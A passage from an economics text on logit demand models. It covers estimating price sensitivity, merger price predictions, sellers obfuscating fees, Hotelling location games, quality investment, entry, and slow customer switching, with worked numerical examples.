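The equilibrium of the covered duopoly shows how large this error can be. Let A be provider 1's quality minus provider 2's, and let C be provider 1's unit cost minus provider 2's. In a nearly even market, two thirds of provider 1's net advantage, A − C, becomes a difference in markups. Provider 1's fee minus provider 2's is therefore (2A + C)/3, and the log odds of choosing provider 1 are β(A − C)/3. If provider 1's quality is higher by 0.30 and costs are equal, provider 1 charges 0.20 more and still has the larger share.

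Now suppose an analyst compares many cities, where A and C vary independently with variances V_A and V_C. A regression of the log odds on the fee gap estimates

β × (V_C − 2V_A) / (V_C + 4V_A)

If quality never varies, the estimate equals β. If the variance of the cost gap is eight times that of the quality gap, the estimate is half of β. If the cost gap's variance is only twice as large, the estimate is zero, and customers seem not to care about fees. If quality varies even more relative to cost, customers seem to prefer higher fees.

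An instrument solves the problem by isolating fee changes unrelated to quality. The cost gap is a suitable instrument in this example. If C rises by 0.30, the fee gap rises by 0.10 and the log odds fall by 0.10β. Dividing the change in the log odds by the change in the fee gap gives −β, however much quality varies between cities.

Good instruments are hard to find. Nevo notes that researchers rarely have cost data for each brand. Many instead use the characteristics of rival products, which affect a firm's markup but should not affect how much customers like its product. This fails if firms redesign their products in response to changes in demand that also affect prices. Researchers can also use the price of the same brand in other cities, which reflects shared production costs. But if news that fibre prevents cancer raises demand for a cereal everywhere, those prices reflect demand as well.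 With data from several markets, researchers can give each brand its own constant, which absorbs any quality that does not vary between markets.

### Unit cost from a fee and a share

Firms rarely publish their unit costs, but the first-order condition gives an estimate:

c_i = p_i − 1/[β(1 − s_i)]

Suppose two identical providers each charge 5 and serve 30% of potential customers, while 40% buy nothing. If β is 0.8, the markup is 1/(0.8 × 0.7), or 1.79, and the unit cost is 3.21. Underestimating β overstates the markup and understates the cost. Here, any β below about 0.29 implies a negative unit cost, so the analyst would know that something is wrong.

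The calculation also assumes that the providers set their fees independently. If they were maximising their joint profit, the markup would be 1/(βs_0), or 3.13, and the same fee and shares would imply a unit cost of 1.88. Because the original cost estimate assumes that the providers are competing, it is not independent evidence that they are.

### Letting β vary between customers

In 1995 Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes extended the method to customers with different tastes and applied it to twenty years of car sales. Economists call the result a random-coefficients logit model, because β and the value of features such as size or horsepower vary by customer.

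When customers differ in price sensitivity, market shares no longer have a simple formula, so the analyst guesses how much tastes vary and predicts the shares by simulating a population of customers. If a product's predicted share is too small, the analyst raises its average quality by the logarithm of the ratio of its observed share to its predicted share. The same formula lowers the quality if the predicted share is too large, and the analyst repeats the adjustment until all the shares match. A regression with instruments then separates the effect of price from unobserved quality. The analyst repeats these steps with different amounts of taste variation and chooses the amount that leaves unobserved quality least correlated with the instruments.

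Letting price sensitivity vary across customers changes the estimated elasticities. In a plain logit model, the elasticity for a product with a small share is roughly −βp, so cheaper products automatically face less elastic demand. In Pierson's restaurant study, customers differ in location and demographic group but share a β of 0.49 per dollar. Meals cost between $2.25 and $6, so elasticities range from about −1.1 to about −3.0. That range comes from the formula and is not evidence about whether people who buy cheap meals care less about price. With random coefficients, a cheap product can have very elastic demand if it mainly attracts price-sensitive customers. Nevo gives Kellogg's Corn Flakes as a possible example.

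The restaurant study also shows that omitting quality from the model does not always push the estimate of β towards zero. Customers needed a discount of about five cents to wait one more second, which implies that they valued their time at roughly ten times the average wage. When Pierson left waiting time out of the model, the estimate of β rose by about 10%, to 0.54.

### Predicting the effect of a merger

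Competition authorities use estimates of β to predict how much a merger would raise prices. Gregory Werden and Luke Froeb proposed a logit version of this calculation in 1994. The analyst works out each firm's unit cost from its fee, share and β, then solves for the fees the merged firm would choose.

Suppose the two providers that charge 5 merge and keep both services. Let x be β times the resulting fee increase. Before the merger β(p − c) is 1/0.7, and afterwards it must equal 1/s_0, as for any two providers that maximise joint profit. Each provider's share relative to that of buying nothing starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.75 × exp(−x), so

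1/0.7 + x = 1 + 1.5 × exp(−x)

The solution is x = 0.49. Since β does not appear in this equation, the predicted increase is 0.49/β. Estimating β at half its true value would therefore double the predicted increase.

| β | Implied unit cost | Predicted fee increase | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 3.21 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 1.6 | 4.11 | 0.31 | 6% |

This makes the prediction only as reliable as the estimate of β. Pierson cites Raphael Thomadsen's study of burger restaurants in California, which gave a 90% confidence interval for β from 0.14 to 1.68. If an analyst had only that interval, the largest predicted increase would be twelve times the smallest.

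The predicted increase also depends on the assumed market size. If the analyst counts a third fewer potential customers, the same sales give each provider 45% of the market and leave only 10% who buy nothing. With β still at 0.8, the predicted increase rises from 12% to 35%, because few customers in the model would now give up the service.

A merger can also reduce costs. With β = 0.8, the fee would stay at 5 if the unit cost fell by more than 40%, from 3.21 to 1.88. Pierson proves that in a broad class of pricing games, a merger without such savings raises the prices of all firms, including those that did not merge.

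A model that ignores differences between customers can underestimate how much a merger would raise the fee. In Tao and Xu's two-group market, a merger would raise it from 2.81 to 3.89, but a plain logit model that matches the original fee, shares and unit cost predicts only 3.48. Because 36% of people buy nothing, the plain model implies that most customers who leave one firm would give up the service. But more than half of those non-buyers belong to the more price-sensitive group, most of whom buy from neither firm. About 60% of the customers who leave one firm would go to the other, so the merged firm would keep more of them than plain logit predicts.

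In Grigolon's study of the car market, the data rejected plain logit in favour of both a random-coefficients model and a nested logit model, which sorts cars into classes and lets customers switch more readily within a class. The two models gave different predictions about which cars customers would switch to, but similar predictions of price increases from mergers.

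## Sellers who make fees harder or easier to compare

Two identical providers in a covered market each earn 1/β, or μ, so both gain when customers get worse at comparing fees. Providers can make comparison harder by splitting a fee into a dozen separate charges, or easier by publishing one all-inclusive price. Economists call deliberately making fees harder to compare "obfuscation". It adds error to customers' choices rather than differences in taste, so customers get nothing in return for the higher fees.

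### Spending to confuse customers

Suppose the providers first decide how much to spend on confusing customers, then see the resulting μ, and then set their fees. If they spend z_1 and z_2, let μ = φ(z_1 + z_2), where each extra unit of spending raises μ by less than the one before. In the second stage both charge c + 2μ and earn μ, so in the first stage provider 1 maximises

φ(z_1 + z_2) − z_1

Provider 1 stops spending where φ′ = 1, because another unit of spending would raise its profit by no more than the unit costs. That unit would also raise the rival's profit by 1, but provider 1 ignores this. Providers that maximised their combined profit would keep spending until φ′ = 1/2.

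Let φ(z) be the square root of z, so that customers are perfectly rational if neither provider spends anything. Total spending is then 0.25, which makes μ 0.50 and the markup 1. The condition fixes only this total, so one provider may pay all of it and earn 0.25 after costs, while its rival earns 0.50. If the providers acted together, they would spend a total of 1 and double the markup to 2.

Confusing customers is profitable here only because it raises the rival's fee. When fees are equal, customers split evenly at any μ, so more noise brings a provider no extra customers. But if μ rises by 1, the rival raises its fee by 2. Each unit increase in the rival's fee gives provider 1 another β/4 of the market, and at a markup of 2μ those customers are worth 1/2. The rival's increase of 2 therefore raises provider 1's profit by 1. If the rival set its fee without knowing about the extra noise,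 provider 1 would gain nothing.

### Basov and Danilkina's oligopoly

*Bertrand Oligopoly with Boundedly Rational Consumers* (Basov and Danilkina, 2015) studies this game for any number of firms. It compares the cases where noise is fixed, where firms can add noise, and where firms can reduce it. *Essays in Industrial Organisation* (Danilkina, 2020) includes the full model. Each customer values the service at v and may buy nothing.

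With fixed noise and a value far above cost, n firms each charge a markup of nμ/(n − 1). The markup falls from 2μ with two firms towards μ as n grows, so fees never reach cost. The firms' combined profit falls in the same way.

Because the noise is error, society loses v − c whenever a customer buys nothing. More firms reduce this loss, both by lowering fees and by giving customers more chances to buy. The second effect is largely a product of the logit rule. A customer who chooses completely at random buys two thirds of the time when there are two sellers and 90% of the time when there are nine. Listing the same service nine times would also produce the 90% rate, which is the red-bus, blue-bus problem again.

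When firms can add noise, more competition also reduces obfuscation, because each firm gets a smaller share of the benefit. Danilkina's example uses the square-root function and a service worth 100 more than it costs.

| Firms | μ they create | Markup | Markup if μ stayed at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Danilkina also writes that a monopolist would raise μ until it was close to v − c. The model's pricing formula implies the opposite in this example. A monopolist facing perfectly rational customers charges just under v and earns 100. Before the cost of obfuscation, it would earn 94 at μ = 1 and only 50 at μ = 50. It would spend nothing on obfuscation, because confusing customers would lose it sales and it has no rival whose fee it could push up.

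### Who would pay for clarity

In the third case, spending on customer education lowers μ. Two identical providers each earn μ, so they would refuse to educate customers even if it cost nothing. They would still refuse if customers had an outside option. Each provider's profit would then be μ/(1 + r), where r is again the number of customers who buy nothing for each one it serves. Raising μ also raises r, but 1 + r grows proportionally less than μ, so profit still rises with μ.

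A monopolist may gain from clarity, but Basov and Danilkina prove that it educates customers only if they are already sufficiently rational. For example, if the first unit of spending on education lowers μ by 0.1, the monopolist spends nothing when μ is more than a tenth of v − c.

The true threshold is far lower. Let x be β(v − p) at the monopolist's best fee. Its profit is then (v − c) − μ(1 + x), so making customers perfectly rational would raise profit by μ(1 + x). This would cost at least 10μ, because later units of spending lower μ by less than the first. Partial education gains even less per unit reduction in μ, so education can be profitable only if x is above 9. Since 1 + x + exp(x) equals (v − c)/μ, that requires μ to be less than about 1/8,100 of v − c, when customers hardly make mistakes anyway. The threshold depends heavily on how much education costs. If the first unit of spending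 instead lowered μ by 1, the monopolist would educate customers whenever μ was below about 17% of v − c.

*Joint price and QoS competition with bounded rational customers* (Ait Omar and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to telecommunication providers that compete on price and quality of service. According to Methenitis and colleagues, it extends Basov and Danilkina's results and shows that sellers can benefit when buyers are less rational. By contrast, *Price and capacity decisions of service systems with boundedly rational customers* (2017), a study of services with queues, finds that less rational customers do not necessarily benefit a firm and always reduce social welfare. In the monopoly example, for instance, the firm's profit falls as noise increases until μ reaches half of v − c.

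### When the confusion attaches to one offer

Basov and Danilkina assume that one firm's obfuscation makes every offer harder to judge. Laibson and Gabaix (2004), in *Competition and Consumer Confusion*, reach a different conclusion about competition, finding that firms make their products inefficiently confusing and choose more complexity as competition increases. In their model, firms also cannot profit from educating consumers, because most of the gains go to the consumers.

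In the proof in Gabaix (2004), *14.127 Lecture 5*, each firm simultaneously chooses its price and the amount of noise in customers' evaluation of its product. Customers have a preferred level of complexity, and firms exceed it by an amount proportional to d_n. For uniformly distributed errors with n firms, d_n = 1 − 2/n, which is 0 with two firms, 0.33 with three and 0.80 with ten.

With many rivals, a firm makes a sale only if its product looks better than every alternative. A typical evaluation is not enough, so the firm benefits when customers make larger errors, in both directions, in judging its product. With one equal rival, a firm gains as many customers from extra noise as it loses. The duopolists above have a reason to obfuscate only because their rival observes the noise before setting its fee.

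*Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* also finds that firms respond to competition by obfuscating more instead of lowering prices. In the paper, consumers judge complicated price schedules by sampling parts of them. Whether competition reduces obfuscation thus depends on whether a firm confuses customers about the whole market or mainly about its own product.

### The better seller may want clarity

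Laibson and Gabaix find that firms with lower quality and higher costs choose the most excess complexity. Gabaix adds that a firm much better than its rivals wants very little noise, so that customers can see its advantage.

In the logit duopoly, the leader's profit first falls and then rises with noise. By the earlier equation for the leader's odds, o, its profit is lowest when

ln o = 1 + 2/o

The solution is o = 4.3, a market share of 81%. Making fees easier to compare benefits the leader only if its share is above 81%, and it always hurts the rival.

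Kalaycı and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, model this conflict with uniformly distributed errors and no costs. Suppose one product is worth 10 more than the other, and each seller can add up to 2.5 to the largest possible error in customers' comparison. The seller of the worse product adds the full 2.5, while the seller of the better product adds nothing, charges 7.50 and serves every customer.

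If each seller can instead add as much as 3, the better seller also makes its offer harder to compare, because doing so earns it 7.26, while keeping its offer simple would earn it 7.00. It charges 9.33 and keeps 78% of customers, and the weaker seller charges 2.67. The better seller prefers simple offers only as long as its rival cannot create too much confusion alone.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan et al., 2023), people acquire imperfect information about a product. The designer of a good product may make it more complex so that people rely less on that information. The designer of a bad one may simplify theirs, hoping that errors in the information will make the product look better.

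### Customers who choose how closely to look

In the models so far, customers do not change how much effort they put into comparing fees when sellers obfuscate. Rational inattention models let customers choose that effort. In Matějka and McKay's 2012 model, the symmetric equilibrium price rises continuously with the cost of information and falls with the number of firms. A firm can charge more if customers' prior beliefs favour it.

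With a fixed β and equal quality, a given fee gap always produces the same shares. When customers choose how closely to look at offers, the shares also depend on what they expect to find. If they were certain that both providers charged c + 2μ, they would have no reason to compare. Either provider could then raise its fee without losing anyone, so c + 2μ would not be an equilibrium. Matějka and McKay also find that a new entrant can increase demand for existing firms, as in the earlier example of safe and risky offers. If some customers find it harder than others to learn about offers, firms selling low-quality products may charge the highest prices.

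Janssen and Kasinger (2024), in *Obfuscation and rational inattention*, combine logit demand with a choice between clear and complicated pricing. Two firms with no production costs choose a pricing scheme and then a fee. Customers see a clear fee without effort, but learning about a complicated one costs them μ per unit of information. Complicated pricing also has a small fixed cost.

If both firms choose clear pricing, they play the Bertrand game and earn nothing. If both choose complicated pricing and customers have no reason to favour either, they charge 2μ and each earns μ before the fixed cost. If only one is clear, it serves everyone by charging the highest fee at which customers do not investigate its rival. When customers' beliefs about the rival's fee are normally distributed, this cutoff is the fee they expect minus the variance of their beliefs divided by 2μ. In Janssen and Kasinger's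 benchmark, customers expect a fee of 4 with a variance of 2, so the cutoff is 4 − 1/μ.

| μ | Fee if both are complicated | Profit of each, before the fixed cost | Profit from being the only clear firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.75 |

In the first three rows, a firm whose rival is complicated prefers to be clear. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and earn nothing in equilibrium. In the last row, there are two equilibria, one where both firms are complicated and one where both are clear. Ignoring the fixed cost, the change between these two cases occurs at a μ of about 3.7.

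At that point the complicated fee is 7.50, nearly twice what customers expect. Janssen and Kasinger take beliefs as given and assume customers do not infer the true fees from the difficulty of comparing them. If customers correctly expected an average fee of 2μ, the cutoff would usually exceed μ, and each firm would prefer to be clear. Firms would still obfuscate only if the standard deviation of customers' beliefs were more than about 70% of the fee. The high-fee equilibrium is therefore most plausible where customers buy too rarely to learn what they will pay.

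The model also reverses Laibson and Gabaix's prediction about weaker firms. When both firms obfuscate, the one that customers expect to be more expensive earns less, so it switches to clear pricing first. Switching attracts customers because they notice a clear fee without effort. It would win fewer of them if they had to study every offer to recognise a simple one.

Janssen and Kasinger relate their model to Swedish mobile subscriptions, where fixed fees grew from 54% of revenue in 2011 to 83% in 2017. Telecommunication producer prices fell by about 13% between 2014 and 2020. Both changes are consistent with information becoming easier to obtain, but lower network costs could also have reduced prices.

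Customers also have a free-riding problem. With β = 1 and a unit cost of 1, two identical providers both charge 3. A single customer who learned to compare perfectly would save nothing, because the fees are equal, but if every customer did, both fees would fall to 1. Software could help by making comparison easy for everyone. Methenitis and colleagues argue that if software buyers had enough computing power, sellers could not manipulate their rationality.

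### When three sellers are few and four are many

*Price competition when three are few and four are many* (Topolyan, 2017) studies identical goods whose prices customers perceive with random error. Two or three sellers take the entire consumer surplus. With four or more, customers may keep some of it if cost is low enough relative to the value of the good. Price never equals marginal cost with a finite number of sellers.

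Topolyan's model uses a lottery contest, a rule in which each seller's chance of a sale is its own score divided by the sum of all scores. Logit has this structure too, with exponential scores, but the form of the score matters. If the score is p^(−γ), as in the power form of demand, n sellers stop short of the highest fee customers will pay only if

γ > n/(n − 1)

The limit is 2 for two sellers, 1.50 for three and 1.33 for four. Topolyan's pattern therefore appears whenever γ is above 1.33 but no higher than 1.50. At γ = 1.50, four sellers would charge nine times their unit cost, so customers keep some surplus only if the good is worth more than that to them.

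Under the additive logit rule with the same ceiling on fees, how many sellers it takes to bring fees below the ceiling depends on μ relative to v − c. Two sellers both charge the ceiling if μ is at least half of v − c, and three all do if μ is at least two thirds of v − c. There is no general reason for the cutoff to fall between three and four sellers.

### Laboratory markets

In an experiment with 48 students, Kalaycı and Potters tested whether sellers exploit confusion. Each market had two sellers, whose products differed in quality, and two buyers. Sellers first chose how many attributes, from one to five, would describe their product, and then set a price. Extra attributes cost nothing and didn't change the quality, but buyers had to calculate a weighted sum to work out what the quality was. They had 15 seconds to choose. The game lasted 30 periods, and participants switched between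 markets.

Buyers made mistakes in about 30% of cases, including buying nothing when a worthwhile product was available, and lost about 6% of the best available payoff on average. The probability of a mistake was 35 percentage points higher if at least one seller used more than one attribute. Further attributes had little effect, which suggests that confusion jumps once a seller uses more than one attribute, instead of following the smooth function φ in the theory. The probability of a mistake was only about 3 percentage points higher for each extra attribute the better offer had relative to the worse one. Most of the confusion therefore seems to have affected the whole comparison, as Basov and Danilkina assume.

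Sellers used more than one attribute 65% of the time. The seller with the better product did so slightly less often, but the size of its advantage made no clear difference. Averaged across the two sellers, asking prices were 1.9 points higher for each additional attribute.

To test whether confusion caused the higher prices, Kalaycı and Potters replaced the buyers with computers that always chose the best offer. The number of attributes then had no effect on prices, and sellers earned 12 points less per period. This is good evidence that buyers' mistakes matter, because sellers could have used attributes to coordinate on high prices in either treatment. But the sample was small, with eight independent groups across the two treatments.

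The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, later ran two related experiments in which sellers could complicate the price itself. Its *Effects of Price Complexity on Market Outcomes* (2024) describes three treatments: a single price, up to eight sub-prices, and up to sixteen. Buyers had to add the sub-prices to find the total.

The CFPB's *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (2024) reports that average asking prices were more than 60% higher with sixteen sub-prices than with one, and transaction prices were more than 70% higher. The share of choices that were mistakes rose from a little over 1% to more than 17%. It also found that sellers could compete for sales by making their prices more complex, and that standard equilibria apparently did not hold. In the two-stage logit model, a provider adds noise only to make its rival charge more, whereas the laboratory sellers could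 also use complexity to win customers from a cheaper rival.

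## Location, quality and entry decided before fees

A shop chooses its site, and a software company chooses its features, long before setting a fee. Noise in customers' choices affects these earlier decisions because it determines how much the providers can charge later.

### Two shops on Hotelling's street

Suppose the two shops on Hotelling's street can choose where to stand. The street still has a length of 1, travel costs t per unit of distance, and production costs nothing. If both shops must charge the same fixed fee, each gains by moving right next to the other, on the side with more customers, so they end up side by side at the centre. Economists call this the principle of minimum differentiation. *Product Differentiation* (Anderson, 2005) lists the similarities between colas, petrol stations and party platforms among those the principle has been used to explain.

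*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) refuted Hotelling's argument that the principle also holds when shops choose their fees. Shops at the same point play the Bertrand game and earn nothing. Shops that are close together but not at the same point have no equilibrium in definite fees. For example, if t is 1 and the shops stand at 0.3 and 0.7, the first-order conditions give fees of 1 and profits of 0.50. But a shop that charges just under 0.60 wins every customer, including those beyond its rival, and earns almost 0.60. When two separate shops are the same distance from opposite ends of the street, an equilibrium exists only if neither is inside the middle half.

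If travel cost instead rises with the square of distance, an equilibrium exists at every pair of sites, and each shop gains by moving as far as possible from the other.

Xefteris (2013), in *Hotelling was Right*, later proved that the original game does have an equilibrium in which both shops choose the same site. The shops will stay there only if they both earn a profit. They can because every customer has to buy, so Baye and Morgan's equilibria with random fees and positive profits apply.

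### How much noise brings the shops together

If customers instead choose by the logit rule, comparing fee plus travel cost, two shops at the centre each charge 2μ and earn μ, so sharing a site no longer eliminates profits. De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*, found that any number of firms will locate at the centre and charge more than cost if tastes vary enough. The variation required depends on which decisions the firms make first.

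With fixed equal fees, two shops at the centre have no reason to move apart, even without noise in customers' choices. If one moves a distance δ to the left, it gets closer to the customers on its left but further from those on its right, who now outnumber them. It therefore loses business at any μ.

With three or more shops, each has less than half the market, where the logit curve bends so that a shop gains more from being slightly closer than it loses from being slightly further away. For a shop with share s, a small move changes the share by about

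s(1 − s) × (t/μ) × δ² × [(1 − 2s) × t/(2μ) − 1]

With n shops, s is 1/n, so if μ is at least (t/2)(1 − 2/n), the bracket is negative and all the shops stay at the centre. For three shops, this threshold is t/6.

If shops choose site and fee together, one that leaves the centre can also raise its fee and serve only nearby customers, so its share s may be very small. The bracket is still negative for every s when μ is at least t/2, so any number of shops will then stay at the centre. Two shops will stay with much less noise, down to a threshold of about 0.08t found by numerical search. Below that, at μ = 0.05 and t = 1, two central shops earn 0.05 each, but one of them could move a quarter of the street away, charge 0.25 and earn 0.07.

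The threshold is far higher if the shops see each other's sites before setting fees. Moving apart gives customers at each end a clearer preference, so fewer of them are close to indifferent and both shops can charge more. A small move from the centre changes a shop's profit by about

δ² × [t²/(4μ) − t/3]

which is positive whenever μ is below 0.75t. With μ = 0.25 and t = 1, a shop that moves a fifth of the street away keeps 49% of customers, its fee rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and its profit from 0.25 to 0.27. With μ = 1, the same move hardly affects fees and slightly lowers its profit.

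| Game | Noise needed to keep every shop at the centre |
|---|---|
| Two shops, fixed equal fees | none |
| Three shops, fixed equal fees | 0.17t |
| Two shops, site and fee chosen together | 0.08t |
| Two shops, sites first and then fees | 0.75t |

*Location Equilibria Under Alternative Solution Concepts* also finds that shops locate further apart when they choose sites first, and illustrates this with logit simulations.

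Some noise is also needed because customers at different points on the street are like the groups in a mixed logit model. When μ is very low, a shop's profit can therefore have two peaks, and there may be no equilibrium in fees. d'Aspremont and colleagues had already warned that removing the jumps in demand does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium.

How close together firms position themselves also depends on the kind of randomness in customers' choices. In *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (2019), customers also choose partly at random, but the shops keep a fixed distance from their neighbours even without price competition. *Restoring the Principle of Minimum Differentiation in Product Positioning* (Rhee, de Palma and colleagues, 1992) applies random tastes to product design. Buyers care about some attributes that firms cannot observe, which again gives firms a reason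 to sell similar products.

The shops choose the same fees and sites whether μ measures taste or error, but the best sites differ. With equal fees, the centre is the best place for both shops once μ reaches 0.5t when it measures taste, but only once it reaches t when it measures error. Moving the shops apart leads more people to buy from the nearer one. When μ measures taste, some of these people give up a shop they would otherwise have preferred, which offsets half the saving in travel. So if the shops choose sites before fees, they are too far apart when μ measures taste and is 0.6t, and too close together when it measures error and is 0.9t.

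### Investing in quality

Suppose two identical providers can raise quality before they set fees, and quality a costs each provider ka²/2 however many customers it serves. The earlier equation for the leader's odds o implies that one more unit of quality raises the leader's profit by o²/(o² + o + 1). When the providers are equal, o is 1 and the gain is one third.

This is less than the improvement is worth, which is one half because it benefits the half of customers who buy from that provider. The provider would gain that amount if the rival kept its fee unchanged, but the rival responds by cutting its fee, which takes away a third of the gain. Both providers therefore invest too little, at any μ and whether the noise is taste or error.

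Noise does affect whether the two providers invest equally. A provider gains more from raising quality when its market share is larger. When the leader has 80% of the market, another unit of quality earns it 0.76 but would earn the follower only 0.05. If customers respond strongly to small differences, a provider that moves ahead wants to move further ahead. Equal investment is an equilibrium only if the noise, μ, is at least about 0.11/k. With k = 1 and μ = 0.25, both choose a quality of 0.33. With μ = 0.05, one chooses 0.94 and serves 94% of customers, and the other invests almost nothing.

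A larger market spreads the cost of quality over more customers, which lowers k and makes the unequal outcome more likely. According to Anderson, when all customers rank products in the same order, firms avoid offering the same quality because price competition would be ruinous, and the better firm earns more. Anderson adds that firms invest more in quality in larger markets if the cost of quality is mainly sunk.

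### The markup with n providers

Basov and Danilkina's formula for the markup with n firms follows from the first-order condition, p − c = μ/(1 − s). Identical providers in a covered market each have a share of 1/n, so

p − c = μn/(n − 1)

The markup is 1.5μ with three providers and 1.11μ with ten, and it never falls below μ.

If tastes are exponentially distributed with scale μ, the markup is μ for any number of firms n, as noted earlier. Perloff and Salop proved that the markup falls to zero as n grows if there is a limit to how much anyone values a brand. The table compares markups under four taste distributions, with the duopoly markup set to 100 for each.

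| Providers | Uniform | Normal | Gumbel (logit) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 67 | 67 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 37 | 56 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 22 | 51 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 17 | 50 | 100 |

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, attribute the differences to the upper tail of the taste distribution. A firm sells only to customers who like its product best, and it can charge them roughly the gap in value between their favourite and their second choice. As more firms enter, customers' favourites and second choices both get better. With uniform tastes, both approach the maximum and the gap closes quickly. With exponential tastes, the average gap is always μ. With normal tastes, the gap shrinks very slowly, so going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves the markup. If the tail is fatter than exponential,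 the gap widens and entry eventually raises fees.

Even when valuations are bounded, markups can fall slowly as firms are added. Gabaix and colleagues give an example in which the markup falls only with the square of the logarithm of n, the number of firms. They also obtain nearly the same markups from two other demand models, including one in which customers spend a fixed sum instead of buying one unit.

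Their evidence from real markets is suggestive. They cite research showing that mutual funds charge markups of more than 1% of assets in most asset classes, even those with hundreds of funds. A study of small American markets found that markups fell rapidly as the number of competitors rose to about three, then levelled off above zero. However, research on retailing found larger shops in larger cities, which suggests that markups there fall with competition. The model assumes identical firms, so it cannot explain why some funds charge much more than others.

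A simpler reason fees may stay high is that customers know only a few of the firms. Perloff and Salop show that if each customer knows a random k of the n brands, the fee is the same as in a market with k firms. In a logit market with a thousand providers, customers who each compare only two would still pay a markup of 2μ.

### Does free entry bring too many providers?

Let each provider pay a fixed cost of K per potential customer in the market. With n providers in a covered market, each earns μ/(n − 1) before this cost. Providers enter until that equals K, which gives

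n = 1 + μ/K

If the noise reflects real differences in taste, the log-sum formula implies that having n providers instead of one is worth μ log n to the average customer. Subtracting the entry costs, nK per customer, and maximising gives an optimum of n = μ/K. Free entry brings μ/K + 1 providers, one more than the optimum. With μ = 1 and K = 0.1, 11 providers enter when 10 would be best, which lowers welfare by only about 0.005 per customer.

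The extra provider matters more in a small market. A second provider is worth 0.69μ to customers but earns μ, so if the entry cost K is between these values, it enters even though K exceeds its value to customers.

de Palma, Anderson and Nesterov (1995), in *Oligopolistic Competition and the Optimal Provision of Products*, proved that entry is excessive in covered markets whenever the logarithm of the taste density is concave, which includes logit. Two opposing forces are at work, as Anderson explains. A new firm ignores the profit it takes from existing firms, which encourages too much entry, but it also cannot charge for all the benefit it brings to customers, which encourages too little.

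The second force can dominate when customers are free to buy nothing. Let R be the odds of buying nothing rather than choosing a particular provider that charges its unit cost. The optimum, with fees at cost, is then μ/K − R, and free entry gives

n = 1 + μ/K − R × exp(1 + K/μ)

The number of providers that enter can exceed the optimum by at most one, but it can fall short by many. In the table, the number of providers is continuous, and again μ = 1 and K = 0.1.

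| Value of buying nothing | R | Providers with free entry | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must buy | 0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Equal to the service at cost | 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Better than the service at cost by μ | 2.72 | 2.8 | 7.3 |

In the last row, the market creates a net benefit of 0.30 per potential customer, compared with 0.57 at the optimum. This loss comes partly from fees above cost and partly from missing providers. The calculation agrees with Anderson and de Palma's general finding in *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation* that any excess of products in a logit market is negligible, but a shortage may be serious.

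All these comparisons assume that μ reflects customers' tastes. If it reflects their errors instead, and everyone must buy, a single provider could serve the whole market equally well. Free entry still brings 1 + μ/K providers, so the unnecessary fixed costs add up to μ per customer. With μ = 1, this loss is 1.00, about two hundred times the loss when μ reflects taste. More entry lowers fees, but this only transfers money from providers to customers.

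Even when choices reflect customers' tastes, the value of variety depends on the tail of the taste distribution. Gabaix and colleagues calculate that if preferences are normal with a standard deviation of $1, a million toothpaste producers would give customers an average surplus of at most $5.25 per tube. Under the logit rule with the same standard deviation, the corresponding benefit, μ log n, would be $10.77.

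Entry is also less efficient when each firm competes only with its neighbours. Shops spaced evenly round a circular street charge a markup of t/n, and free entry brings in twice as many shops as would minimise total travel and fixed costs. In Chen and Riordan's spokes model, where firms compete spatially but not only with their neighbours, the market can offer too many or too few varieties, and fees stay above cost however many firms enter.

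### Unequal firms and product ranges

When firms differ in quality, the wrong ones can also enter. As described earlier, a weak product may enter a well-covered market even though it costs society more than it contributes. Anderson and de Palma add that in a market where many people buy nothing, even low-quality goods are underproduced and too few firms may enter. If fixed costs are the same at every quality, the right firms tend to enter. If better products have higher fixed costs, the market may supply low-quality products where high-quality ones would be better.

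A firm can also enter with several products. Anderson and de Palma (2005), in *Market Performance with Multiproduct Firms*, study customers who first choose a firm and then one of its products, as diners choose a restaurant before they see the menu. Firms decide whether to enter, then how many products to offer, and finally what to charge. Too many firms enter, and each offers too few products. A wider range makes a firm more attractive, so its rivals cut their fees. Firms keep their ranges narrow to avoid these cuts, and the higher profits attract more entrants.

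In the earlier example, listing a second brand would raise the provider's profit from 1 to 1.37 if the rival kept its fee at 2. But the rival cuts its fee, and the provider earns only 1.26, so it will not launch the brand if doing so costs 0.30.

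## Repeated pricing: slow-switching customers, collusion and pricing software

So far, customers have responded to fees at once, and each provider has set its fee without regard to earlier ones. When two providers compete for years, customers may take time to switch, and each provider can react to the other's past fees. Slow switching and these reactions can each raise fees above c + 2/β.

### Customers who switch slowly

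Suppose customers reconsider their provider at a rate k, and those who reconsider choose by the logit rule. If s is provider 1's logit share at the posted fees and x is its actual share, then

dx/dt = k(s − x)

With k = 0.5 per year, customers reconsider every two years on average, and the gap between the actual share and the logit share halves every 1.4 years.

Let two identical providers start with half the market each, commit to a fee for good, and discount future profit at a rate r. Provider 1's share after t years is s + (1/2 − s) × exp(−kt). Multiplying by the markup and adding up discounted profit over all years gives

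[(p1 − c)/r] × [ks + r/2]/(k + r)

The second fraction is a weighted average of the logit share and the starting share of one half. At equal fees, raising p1 lowers s by β/4 per unit, but lowers this average by only (β/4) × k/(k + r). The provider gains 1/2 per unit of fee from the customers it keeps. Setting that equal to the loss gives

p − c = (2/β)(1 + r/k)

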